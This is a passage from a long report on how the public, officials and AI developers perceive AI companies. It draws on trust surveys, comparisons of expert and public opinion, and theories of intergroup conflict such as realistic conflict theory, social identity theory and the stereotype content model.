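| Don't cut corners | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Don't feel superior | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues stress unintended consequences, where AI scientists scored lowest. But AI scientists trail scientists in general most on trustworthiness, by 0.59 points. The gaps in shared values and unintended consequences are equal, and the gap in competence is less than half that size. As in the Morning Consult survey, respondents doubted ability less than character. Still, they thought AI scientists hardly any more arrogant or likely to cut corners than other scientists. The trustworthiness score of 2.97 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the public is closer to undecided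 about AI scientists than opposed to them.

Novelty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Far more people had tried AI by 2025 than a year or two earlier, yet the scores for AI scientists did not change significantly between the two rounds.

Political ideology, measured from conservative to liberal rather than by party, mattered very little to opinions of AI scientists. Liberals rated every kind of scientist higher than conservatives did, by 1.32 points for climate scientists and 0.85 for scientists in general. For AI scientists the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31 percent of the variation in opinions of climate scientists, 17 percent for scientists in general in 2025, and 2 percent for AI scientists. Ideology and the news outlets people follow together accounted for 49, 38 and 7 percent. Ideology also did not predict whether people wanted the federal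 government to fund AI research, although it did for the other two fields. The best predictor for AI was whether people thought the research was beneficial.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, lead researcher Dror Walter said that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Views of AI companies may now be dividing by party. Laughlin found that Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18, the widest gap since Morning Consult began tracking it. In the Demand Progress poll, 78 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans distrusted AI developers on safety. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that the images of AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right".

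Liberals are slightly more favorable toward AI scientists, while Democrats are clearly more critical of AI companies. These findings are compatible because American liberals tend to think well of scientists and badly of large corporations. Opinions of AI scientists therefore can't substitute for opinions of AI companies, even though the companies employ many of the scientists. It's also unclear whether people who rated "AI scientists" had in mind a professor or somebody at OpenAI.

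### Where the picture comes from

Some of the distrust of AI companies may come from a general distrust of businesses that seek a profit. *Anti-Profit Beliefs* (Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron, 2017) reports seven studies of how Americans judge such businesses. In one, participants read about imaginary organisations labelled "for-profit" or "non-profit", and expected the for-profit ones to do more harm. In another, participants thought an imaginary firm could increase its long-run profits by doing more damage to society. Because the organisations were imaginary, participants couldn't have been judging them on their record. AI companies presumably face the same distrust, whatever they do.

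A general suspicion of profit applies to every company, so it might lower opinion of the whole industry, but it can't explain why people like some technology firms better than others. Voters in the Veleonis survey preferred Apple and Microsoft, which make enormous profits, to OpenAI and Anthropic, which still spend more cash than they take in, as IPS Journal points out.

Films may also shape how the public sees the people who build AI, since few people know an AI scientist personally. According to *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018), Americans learn about scientists of all kinds mainly from the news, films and television, and fictional scientists are typically white men, sometimes with mixed motives. In *Who Makes AI?*, Cave and colleagues (2023) examined 142 influential films from 1920 to 2020. They found 116 AI scientists, of whom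 nine were women, and the male genius was a recurring figure.

A study of this kind can show what appears on screen but not what audiences take away from it. The survey by Walter and colleagues gives a rough check. Respondents didn't think AI scientists were unusually arrogant, as we would expect them to if they had got their idea of AI scientists from the arrogant geniuses in films. The low score for unintended consequences fits the films better, since the standard plot is about a creation that escapes its maker's control, but people could also have got that view from newspapers alone.

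Experience with earlier technology companies is a more promising explanation. According to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers*, TechCrunch's AI editor, Russell Brandom, argues that people reject the industry's plans for AI largely because of what social media did to them. He cites a survey in which 64 percent of Americans thought social media had harmed democracy. This would explain the poor ratings of Meta and Zuckerberg, and perhaps those of Musk's companies. It explains less well how people see Anthropic, which has never run a social network, unless they stereotype it by assuming that technology companies are much alike.

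An essay in IPS Journal argues that reputations carry over because people judge a product's safety by whether they trust the institutions that make, sell and regulate it. Most people can't assess a safety claim about a language model, just as they can't assess a vaccine trial. On this view, knowing more about the technology would not do much to improve the companies' image. The share of Americans who consider vaccination extremely important fell from 64 percent in 2001 to 40 percent in 2024, which the essay attributes more to declining trust in institutions than to new evidence.

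Average net trust in AI brands rose along with chatbot use until October 2025, then fell while use kept rising. Laughlin connects the fall with a run of bad headlines about layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbots' effects on privacy and mental health. The timing fits this explanation but is the only evidence for it, and other things happened that winter as well. If the headlines did cause the fall, then part of the public's picture of AI companies is a reaction to actual events, which matters when judging how much of that picture is false.

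Trust in ChatGPT varies so much between countries that explanations which apply equally everywhere look doubtful on their own. Morning Consult measures net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. It was 80 in Nigeria, 72 in India and 55 in Brazil, but 18 in the United States, 11 in the United Kingdom and 3 in Canada. The same films about robots are available in all these countries, and OpenAI seeks a profit in all of them. Some of the gap may come from the surveys, because people in some countries answer almost any question more positively, and surveys in poorer countries often reach better-off people. But these effects would have to be very large to explain the difference between Nigeria and the United States. Local news and what people expect AI to do for their own prospects seem more likely to matter.

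### Legislators, local officials and regulators

The evidence about how officials see AI companies is limited. It consists mainly of speeches, hearings, bills and votes, which show what some officials wanted others to hear. It includes nothing like Morning Consult's 32 statements or the 13 in the study of scientists, so officials' views can't be compared with the public's trait by trait.

The officials who speak most about AI companies are the ones who want to regulate them. Senator Schiff and Representative Jacobs make a case that doesn't depend on the companies' character, whereas Senator Warren criticises tech billionaires as a type. All three are Democrats, but The Straits Times notes that calls for federal action cross party lines, from Senator Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump. Bannon holds no office, however, and the views of a few prominent people don't show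 how common an opinion is among the 535 members of Congress.

Trump may prefer voluntary commitments because he trusts the companies, but he could equally favor the same policy because he thinks that their motives matter less than beating China, or that regulators would do a worse job.

Another weakness of speeches is that politicians tailor them to their audience. A senator who privately admires Google's engineers can still attack the company at a televised hearing because voters are angry. Another who thinks the industry is reckless may keep quiet because it is building a data centre in her state. Hearings probably make officials' views of the companies look more negative than they are, since committees tend to summon executives when something has gone wrong.

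Votes are also hard to interpret. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, but a senator could have voted that way to protect the powers of the states, without having any view of the companies.

Legislators may think better of AI companies than most of their constituents do, if they resemble other people with similar incomes. Members of Congress earn $174,000 a year, and in Laughlin's survey people with incomes above $100,000 were among the few who trusted AI companies on balance. Legislators also meet the companies' lobbyists, which most people don't. This is a guess based on data about the public, and party, district and personal experience could easily outweigh income.

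Local officials deal with AI companies mostly over data centres, the large and often unpopular buildings that house the computers. Veleonis found that 33 percent of voters would oppose a data centre nearby regardless of the details. When asked which of eight companies they most trusted to run one responsibly, 75 percent chose none or were unsure. County commissioners will have heard such views often at public meetings, but the survey doesn't show whether they agree or think better of the companies after negotiating with them. There is even less evidence of what regulators think, because agency staff seldom give personal opinions of the firms they oversee.

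Surveys provide better evidence of what the public thinks about the relationship between officials and companies. In September 2025 Trump hosted a White House dinner for technology leaders, including Altman and Zuckerberg. When Tech Oversight asked about the dinner in January 2026, 42 percent of respondents said such events let companies exert undue influence on policymakers. In the Veleonis survey, 58 percent of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83 percent distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly.

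An anonymous survey of legislators and their staff using Morning Consult's statements would be cheap and would allow a direct comparison with the public. Without one, the claim that lawmakers see AI developers as greedy or reckless rests on quotations from a few members, most of whom were promoting a bill.

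## How do AI developers see themselves, their critics and the public?

The leaders of AI companies describe their firms as careful builders of a dangerous technology that others would build less carefully, but some of their employees doubt that description. People who work on AI expect much more good from it than the public does, but in surveys they support government regulation about as much. Most of those who answered were academics or students, so the surveys are weak evidence of what staff at OpenAI or Google think.

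### The careful steward

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). This is an unusual promise for a company, and it suggests that OpenAI saw itself as serving everyone's safety.

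All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that they had left, by their own account, to build a company that put safety first, and that they were handing control of their board to experts with only a limited financial stake in the company's success. They also believed a company could lead on safety only if it built advanced models itself.

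Anthropic's chief executive has since defended that belief at length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "middle way" between building AI recklessly fast and leaving it to authoritarian governments, and writes that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed and profit. He also mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he thinks delay can cause deaths too.

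The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), argues in more detail that many organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not prevent it. It says that how dangerous AI is depends on how its builders train, test and restrain it, and that a careful company can improve its rivals' choices by publishing its safety methods and attracting people who want to work somewhere responsible. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He concludes that the world faces less risk with Anthropic in it than without it.

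That conclusion is very hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Rivals may have copied its safety practices, but they may also have worked faster to keep up with it. Amodei's strategy works best when Anthropic is ahead, and he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

The argument also depends on some rival being less careful. Every AI company except the least careful one can truthfully say this, so nearly all of them have a reason to keep going. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supposes, for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He thinks even a sincere person in that position shouldn't set the pace.

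Leaders at other companies talk in similar terms. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing forward at all costs "absurd" in September 2026. It also found that executives and researchers were increasingly convinced that no company could safely slow down alone. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Because the signatories were self-selected, their number doesn't show what share of the industry agrees.

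### Doubts inside the companies

Two months later, employees at two of these companies were questioning whether their employers were careful enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

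Some of these employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. Responding to the report, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back releases even at a cost, and OpenAI's said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson addressed the concern about profit. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees who raised it are unnamed.

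Two dozen people are a small part of the workforce, as Anthropic alone has recruited thousands, and people who talk to reporters about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. But others had already given similar warnings under their own names. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that experts at several companies went public with their concerns in February 2026 and that some resigned, including an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon also left Anthropic in September and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

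Fortune reported that same week that, according to one insider, the more senior employees are, the more they worry, and companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If he is right, many of the most worried people are also among those with the most power to slow things down, and they continue because they think somebody worse would take their place.

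The worried employees agree with careful stewards such as Amodei that the technology is very dangerous, but they doubt that their own company will behave well when safety gets expensive. Their doubt resembles one of the public's complaints, that AI companies put profit first. So part of the mismatch between how the companies see themselves and how the public sees them also exists inside the companies.

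### The same questions for experts and the public

An anonymous staff survey could measure how common these doubts are, but nobody appears to have published one that represents the largest AI companies. Researchers have instead asked the public and various AI experts the same questions.

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these surveys, is from the Pew Research Center. It compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. The experts had written papers for, or spoken at, at least one of 21 AI conferences. Some worked at universities and some at private companies, and their answers represent only those who replied.

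The other expert groups are further from the staff of AI companies:

- Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 1,100 Germans with 119 academics, whom they reached largely through their own networks and lists of published authors.
- Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners in 2025. Most of the practitioners were academics, and both groups were volunteers, mainly European, who answered emails and posts on social media.
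- O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, compared 3,524 American adults with 425 students who were finishing a course in AI in 2021. Most of the students already had technical jobs, but only 12 percent worked directly in AI.

| Survey | Question | Experts, practitioners or students | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
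| McClain and colleagues | AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| McClain and colleagues | AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| McClain and colleagues | AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| McClain and colleagues | Regulation is more likely to be too weak than too strong | 56% | about 60% |
| McClain and colleagues | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
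| Brauner and colleagues | Risk of AI (−100 to +100) | +19 | +35 |
| Brauner and colleagues | Benefit of AI (−100 to +100) | +15 | −5 |
| Loakman and Lin | AI is bad for society at present | 46% | 83% |
| Loakman and Lin | Companies may train AI on public data without the copyright holder's consent | 31% | 4% |
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Support for using AI (five-point scale) | 1.17 points higher | – |
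| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Support for government regulation (five-point scale) | no real difference (0.02 points) | – |

Experts and the public disagree widely about AI itself but hardly at all about whether the government should regulate it. The students in the study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues agreed slightly more than the public, by 0.28 points, with the vaguer idea that somebody should manage AI carefully. Among the public, people who expected AI to do more good were more willing to see it used, but this expectation was only weakly related to whether they wanted it governed. This is evidence against the common assumption that people who like AI will dislike rules for it, although it dates from before ChatGPT.

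The students were also more liberal and less individualistic than the public, and people with those views usually support regulation more. The students might therefore be somewhat less favourable to it than members of the public with the same politics.

The gap on copyright suggests that experts and the public might disagree about rules that affect the experts' own work. Requiring consent would make practitioners' work slower and more expensive, and they were about eight times as likely as the public to think companies could train models without it. Even so, 64 percent of them opposed training without consent. It would be useful to know whether a similar gap exists for safety rules, since researchers can support regulation in general without accepting any limit on their own work.

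#### Why experts like AI more

Experts might judge AI more favourably because they see different facts or because they care less about the risks. Brauner and colleagues give enough detail to separate the two. Each participant rated 15 out of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or AI treating humans as a threat. They said how likely, risky and useful each one was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers then worked out how far the ratings of risk and benefit predicted the overall judgement. On the scale from −100 to +100, the results were roughly:

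- Academics: overall judgement = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit
- Public: overall judgement = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

A given increase in perceived risk lowers the public's judgement of AI almost twice as much as the academics'. Brauner and colleagues emphasise this difference, but it doesn't explain why the public likes AI less on average. Putting the public's average ratings for risk (+35) and benefit (−5) into the academics' formula gives about −20, which matches the public's actual judgement. The academics give risk less weight, but their formula has a lower starting point, which offsets this. Nearly all of the average gap therefore comes from the ratings themselves, and more from the public's lower ratings of benefit than from its higher ratings of risk.

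The academics' average overall judgement of AI was −4, too close to zero to call negative or positive. Compared with the public, they thought AI was less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control, and more likely to improve people's health. They also expected it to favour certain groups of people.

The employees who spoke to Axios in 2026 sound closer to the German public than to these academics on the danger of losing control of AI. The study came out a year before the hacking incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds. But academics and company staff already differed before then. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that many academics doubt that human-level AI is close, and that people in the industry consider them out of touch for it. Surveys of academics could therefore understate both how worried and how excited company staff are.

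#### Experts disagree among themselves

In the Pew survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private firms. People in industry may know more about what companies do to make AI safe. They may also think well of companies because they work for one, and people who distrust companies may have stayed at universities for that reason. The survey doesn't show which of these explains the gap. Still, the 39 percent figure suggests that experts in industry don't all see AI companies as careful.

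The gap between men and women on AI's effects is even wider. Among experts, 63 percent of men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of women. The figure for female experts was still more than twice that for the public.

The practitioners Loakman and Lin surveyed were more pessimistic than Pew's experts. About half thought AI was bad for society, and 51 percent expected it to be bad in future. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of them may stay in the field to improve it, but the way the survey recruited people may explain more of this pessimism. Eighty-three percent of its public sample thought AI was bad for society, against 39 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans in September 2026. The survey therefore seems to have attracted members of the public with strong objections to AI, and it may have attracted similar practitioners.

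*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 330 American adults with *Time* magazine's interviews of the 100 people it named most influential in AI in 2023. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the influential people talked more about regulating it and saw more benefits. Among the influential people, academics, younger people and those who weren't billionaires had views closer to the public's. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential people may talk about regulation to distract from their interest in making money. This suggestion is an example of outsiders assuming the worst about developers' motives. Magazine interviews can't show why people talk about regulation, and only 31 of the 100 came from industry.

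### Critics as "doomers"

Some of the harshest descriptions of the industry's critics come from investors. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs many AI start-ups, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. It claims that a campaign against technology has gone on for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". It also argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is a form of murder. Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, but somebody who works in AI ethics might still feel personally attacked.

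The manifesto belongs to a movement called effective accelerationism, which wants AI to develop as fast as possible with almost no regulation. Justen says accelerationists fear that governments will use AI rules to gain Orwellian powers. He says they also accuse established companies such as Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that these companies talk about safety to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Justen isn't a neutral observer, because he works for a journalism centre that receives money from a large funder of AI safety research, but he criticises every camp for behaving like sports fans. Fewer people call themselves accelerationists than in 2024, but he thinks their ideas persist among Trump's supporters in the technology industry.

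Developers who worry about AI also criticise people who worry more. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay saying that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He was just as critical of the later swing towards talking only about opportunities. Eight months later he wrote that people accuse Anthropic of "doomerism" when it argues for regulation. People evidently apply the word to anyone more worried than they are, so a company with views in the middle can use it about others and still object when it is accused of it.

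Safety advocates disagree about Anthropic. Justen reports that some see a hypocrite that builds what it warns against, while others see the cautious company that may prevent disaster. The second group has more or less adopted Anthropic's view of itself. Any mismatch between how the companies see themselves and how advocates see them therefore involves only some advocates.

### Regulators as slow or ignorant

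Developers tend to doubt regulators' ability more than their intentions. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise but slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. An academic expert told Pew's interviewers that members of Congress at hearings "don't understand it at all", but added that regulating AI was very important. Fifty-three percent of the experts Pew surveyed had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, with little difference between those at universities and those at companies.

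Investors also complain that regulators are unpredictable. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said in June 2026 that he supports clear regulation but finds it hard to build "when there's a moving target". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes him and others who wanted published rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who may use the most advanced models.

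This is almost the reverse of how the public sees AI companies. Most critics consider the companies capable but doubt their motives, whereas Amodei's Treebeard means well but can't keep up. People who see others as well-meaning but slow may well accept the aim of a safety rule but dispute who writes it and how long approval takes.

Technology founders were sceptical of regulation long before the present dispute. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) found that American technology entrepreneurs favoured redistribution and liberal social policies but held conservative views on regulating business, a combination rare among other wealthy groups. The paper traced this partly to general predispositions, which didn't depend on what the public thought of the founders. Technology founders in general differ from today's AI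 developers, but their views are a reason to be careful about blaming opposition to AI rules on recent insults.

### The public as uninformed

There is very little evidence about what developers think of ordinary people. Researchers who study the gap between experts and the public often assume that the public needs to learn more. Loakman and Lin, who are computer scientists, conclude that people should become better informed about AI, although they also want practitioners to spend more time with people outside the industry. Brauner and colleagues call for accessible public education, but they also cite earlier research in which people with more education, or more knowledge of ChatGPT, saw AI as riskier. If that is typical, teaching people how AI works could make them more critical of it.

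Some experts blame their own field. In the Pew survey, 75 percent of the experts said that the people who design AI take men's views into account at least fairly well, but only 44 percent said the same about women's views. Some experts would therefore agree with Americans who feel that AI's leaders don't represent people like them.

Developers' beliefs about what the public thinks of them are even harder to find. Amodei gives some indication in his September essay, where he says that people accuse Anthropic of hype, doomerism and regulatory capture. Those are the complaints of people who follow AI politics closely. When Morning Consult asked ordinary Americans about AI companies, they complained most about misinformation and lost jobs. But Amodei was describing reactions to Anthropic's advocacy, so he may know what everybody else complains about. No published survey seems to have asked the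 staff of AI companies to guess the public's opinion of them, so the size of their meta-perception error, if they make one, is unknown.

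## How could a clash of images produce opposition?

Theories of conflict between groups predict that a bad image of AI companies makes the public more eager to regulate them and the companies more likely to resist. The theories disagree about the source of the hostility. Correcting unflattering images might help a good deal if the hostility comes from wounded pride or mistaken beliefs about the other side, but it would achieve little if the images are a by-product of a clash of interests.

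Psychologists developed these theories by studying boys at summer camps, ethnic minorities, nations and political parties, so any prediction about AI companies is an extrapolation.

### Conflicting interests

Realistic conflict theory holds that groups become hostile when one can get what it wants only at the other's expense. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested this in 1954 on 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* calls the study one of the most cited in social psychology. The boys were about eleven or twelve, came from similar families and had never met. Sherif explains in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that he chose such boys to rule out old grudges or unhappy childhoods as causes of any hostility.

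Researchers posing as camp staff first kept two groups of boys apart and gave each group tasks that needed teamwork. Each group developed its own leaders and rules. The staff then held a tournament with prizes for the winning group only. The boys soon began trading insults, fighting and raiding each other's cabins, and each group described itself favorably and its rival unfavorably.

The researchers then tried to reconcile the groups. Shared meals and films did not help, because the boys used them as chances to insult each other. The researchers succeeded by giving the groups a series of problems that neither could solve alone, such as a water shortage and a broken-down vehicle that was needed to fetch food. At first the groups went back to quarrelling after solving each problem together, but the hostility gradually faded as they completed more joint tasks.

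The boys had no opinion of the other group at the start, so the hostile stereotypes can't have caused the conflict. Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961), in *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, considered correcting the stereotypes with accurate information, but decided against it because earlier research had found that information has little effect on attitudes when it is unrelated to a group's main concerns. The experiment therefore doesn't show that correction fails.

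On this theory, AI companies resist safety rules because testing takes time and money, while the public wants the rules because it bears much of the risk. The two sides form unflattering images of each other only later. A company would fight an expensive rule even if everybody admired the company, but it would stop fighting if the rule helped it get something it badly wanted and couldn't get alone. Slowing AI development might be such a goal, since many AI executives and researchers believe that no company can safely slow down alone. The employees who asked the government for tools to pace AI development wanted help with this kind of problem.

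Sherif also knew a quicker way to unite rival groups, which was to give them a common enemy. This had worked at his 1949 camp, but he left it out in 1954 because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run. American politicians who talk about beating China make a similar appeal, although it unites people behind faster AI development more readily than behind safety rules.

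### Group pride

Henri Tajfel and John Turner, of the University of Bristol, accepted that conflicting interests cause hostility but doubted that they are necessary for it. *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (Tajfel and Turner, 1979) describes experiments that removed every ordinary reason for hostility. The experimenters divided people into two groups on trivial grounds, and in one version openly at random. Each participant then shared out money between pairs of other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Participants didn't interact during the experiment and couldn't award themselves anything.

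Participants still favoured their own group. They cared about fairness too, but many would accept less for their own group in order to beat the other. In an invented example, one option gives their own group 12 and the other group 11, while a second gives their own group 9 and the other group 5. Participants leaned towards options like the second, which gives their own group less but a bigger lead.

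Critics objected that the participants may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and that they did not always act on it. They also asked why a hint about groups should produce competition so much more easily than cooperation.

Tajfel and Turner's explanation, social identity theory, is that people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, once people think of themselves as "we" rather than "I", they want their group to compare well with others. Groups can therefore compete over standing as well as money. Tajfel and Turner give the example of workers who don't especially want higher pay themselves but try to stop another group's pay from catching up with theirs. They admit that the example is imperfect, because a pay gap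 usually brings practical advantages too, and say the two motives are nearly impossible to separate in real life. The same difficulty arises when an AI company fights an inspection, since keeping inspectors out protects both its pride and its profits.

In social identity theory, Tajfel and Turner expect groups at the top that think they deserve their position to react "in an intensely discriminatory fashion" to any attempt to change it. The leaders of AI companies present themselves as careful builders of a dangerous technology, so they may well feel that they have earned the right to decide when a model is safe. An outside inspector with the power to overrule them would challenge that right. But Tajfel and Turner's example is how white people in the American South treated the people they had formerly enslaved, which is very different from a dispute over software testing.

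The theory is less definite about groups that doubt whether they deserve their position, as some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI seem to. *Group status, perceptions of threat, and support for social inequality* (Morrison, Fast and Ybarra, 2009) proposes that high-status groups' support for inequality depends on how threatened their members feel, especially members who identify strongly with the group. If that carries over to companies, the same safety bill might anger a devoted executive but relieve an engineer who doubts that the company deserves its position.

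People are also more defensive about qualities they value. Turner had teams of three students discuss an issue, supposedly as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rate their own team's work and a rival team's. Arts students, who believed verbal intelligence mattered for them, favoured their own team more than science students did. By this logic, a company that prides itself on safety should mind being called reckless more than one that prides itself on speed.

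Pride could also make a company support a safety rule. Groups compare themselves most readily with similar groups, so Anthropic would compare itself more readily with OpenAI than with the public. A company that already tests its models thoroughly might welcome a testing law that its rivals would struggle to meet, because the law would confirm that it is the responsible one. Social identity theory predicts resistance only when a rule lowers the company's standing in a comparison it cares about.

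### Threats to interests and to values

Intergroup threat theory, developed by the psychologist Walter Stephan and his colleagues, covers both conflicts of interest and conflicts over values. A *realistic threat* is a perceived danger to a group's resources, power or safety, and a *symbolic threat* is a perceived danger to its values or way of life. The danger need not be real in either case, so a factory worker who wrongly expects a chatbot to take her job feels the same realistic threat as one who is right.

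Kervyn, Fiske and Yzerbyt, in *Forecasting the Primary Dimension of Social Perception*, compared the two kinds of threat. They asked 105 American adults how Americans in general see 20 groups, such as rich people, Muslims and teenagers, with each participant rating five. Competition for resources accounted for 41 percent of the differences in how warm the groups seemed, meaning how friendly and moral. Adding symbolic threat raised the figure to 65 percent. For friendliness alone, competition no longer predicted the ratings once the researchers accounted for symbolic threat.

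These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 groups. The study also can't show that perceived threat comes before dislike, because people who already dislike a group may look for threats to justify their feelings. Still, it suggests that AI companies could lose goodwill by offending people's values as well as by endangering their jobs. Someone whose job is safe might be appalled if machines took over writing novels and comforting lonely people.

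Companies can experience both kinds of threat too. A licensing law is a realistic threat to an AI company because a regulator could delay its next product. It may also be a symbolic threat, because it implies that the company's promises to behave responsibly aren't enough. An executive could object to that implication even if the licence were free and granted immediately.

### Competent but cold

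The stereotype content model explains why a group gets one unflattering stereotype rather than another. Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed it because psychologists had tended to treat prejudice as simple dislike. In their view, people judge any group mainly on its warmth (whether its intentions are good) and its competence (whether it can carry them out). Cuddy, Fiske and Glick later extended the model to link these judgements to emotions and behaviour.

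The explanation starts with status. For *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues asked 73 students and 38 other adults how American society views 23 groups. The higher a group's status, the more competent people said it seemed. The correlation was 0.98 among the students, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers argue that the two ratings measure different things despite this high correlation, because having a prestigious job is not the same as being capable, and people could believe that a high-status group had merely been lucky.

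Competition lowers warmth, though much less reliably. Across the 23 groups, those that seemed to compete with ordinary people also seemed colder, with correlations of −0.68 among the students and −0.53 among the other adults. But when the researchers calculated the correlation separately for each person, the averages were only −0.22 and −0.11. Kervyn and his colleagues note that in later studies the correlation was at least marginally significant in only 18 of 36 samples from 25 countries, which is why they examined symbolic threat.

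A group with high status that competes with everyone else therefore seems competent but cold. Students in the original study rated rich people 1.7 points higher on competence than on warmth on a five-point scale, the largest gap for any group they rated as more competent than warm. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick report in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people saw the rich as smart but not nice in all 19 nations studied by then. AI companies probably fit the same stereotype, since Americans are more likely to call them innovative than sincere about limiting harm.

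According to Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, people envy groups that seem competent but cold, pity those that seem warm but incompetent, admire those that seem both warm and competent, and feel contempt for those that seem neither. One experiment tested what causes these perceptions by giving participants one of four descriptions of an imaginary immigrant group. The descriptions varied whether the group had prestigious or low-status jobs, and whether it shared power and resources or took them from other people. Status changed only how competent the group seemed, and competition changed only how warm it seemed. The high-status, competitive group attracted the most envy, as the model predicts. Contrary to the model, the low-status, competitive group did not attract the most contempt.

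The last step is behaviour. People cooperate with an envied group when it suits them, because the group has things they want. When a society is under severe stress, they may blame the group and attack it, because it seems both able and willing to cause harm. Cuddy and her colleagues describe people who shop at successful outsiders' stores in ordinary times and loot those stores when order breaks down.

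They tested this map in a telephone survey of 571 American adults, each of whom rated four groups. These are the correlations most relevant to AI companies:

| How Americans see or feel about the group | Americans cooperate and associate with it | Americans attack and fight it |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.64 | −0.10 |
| Warm | 0.53 | −0.34 |
| Envy | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Contempt | −0.33 | 0.54 |

Envy was associated about twice as strongly with cooperation as with attack, so the claim that envy leads to attack has fairly weak support. Contempt predicted attack much better than envy did. In a follow-up study, envy was linked to attack only through anger, which suggests that people can envy a group for years without harming it, then attack it when something makes them angry. The respondents were also describing how they thought Americans treat each group, and no one observed how the respondents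 themselves behaved.

The map predicts that people will go on using chatbots made by AI companies they don't trust, and that something like mass layoffs could quickly turn their grudging cooperation into attack. But supporting safety rules isn't necessarily an attack. Cuddy and her colleagues define active harm as behaviour that explicitly aims to hurt its target, and somebody who wants an AI model tested before release may not want to hurt the company. Angry voters might prefer punitive measures, such as breaking up companies or jailing executives, whether or not those measures made AI safer.

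### How mismatched images make conflict worse

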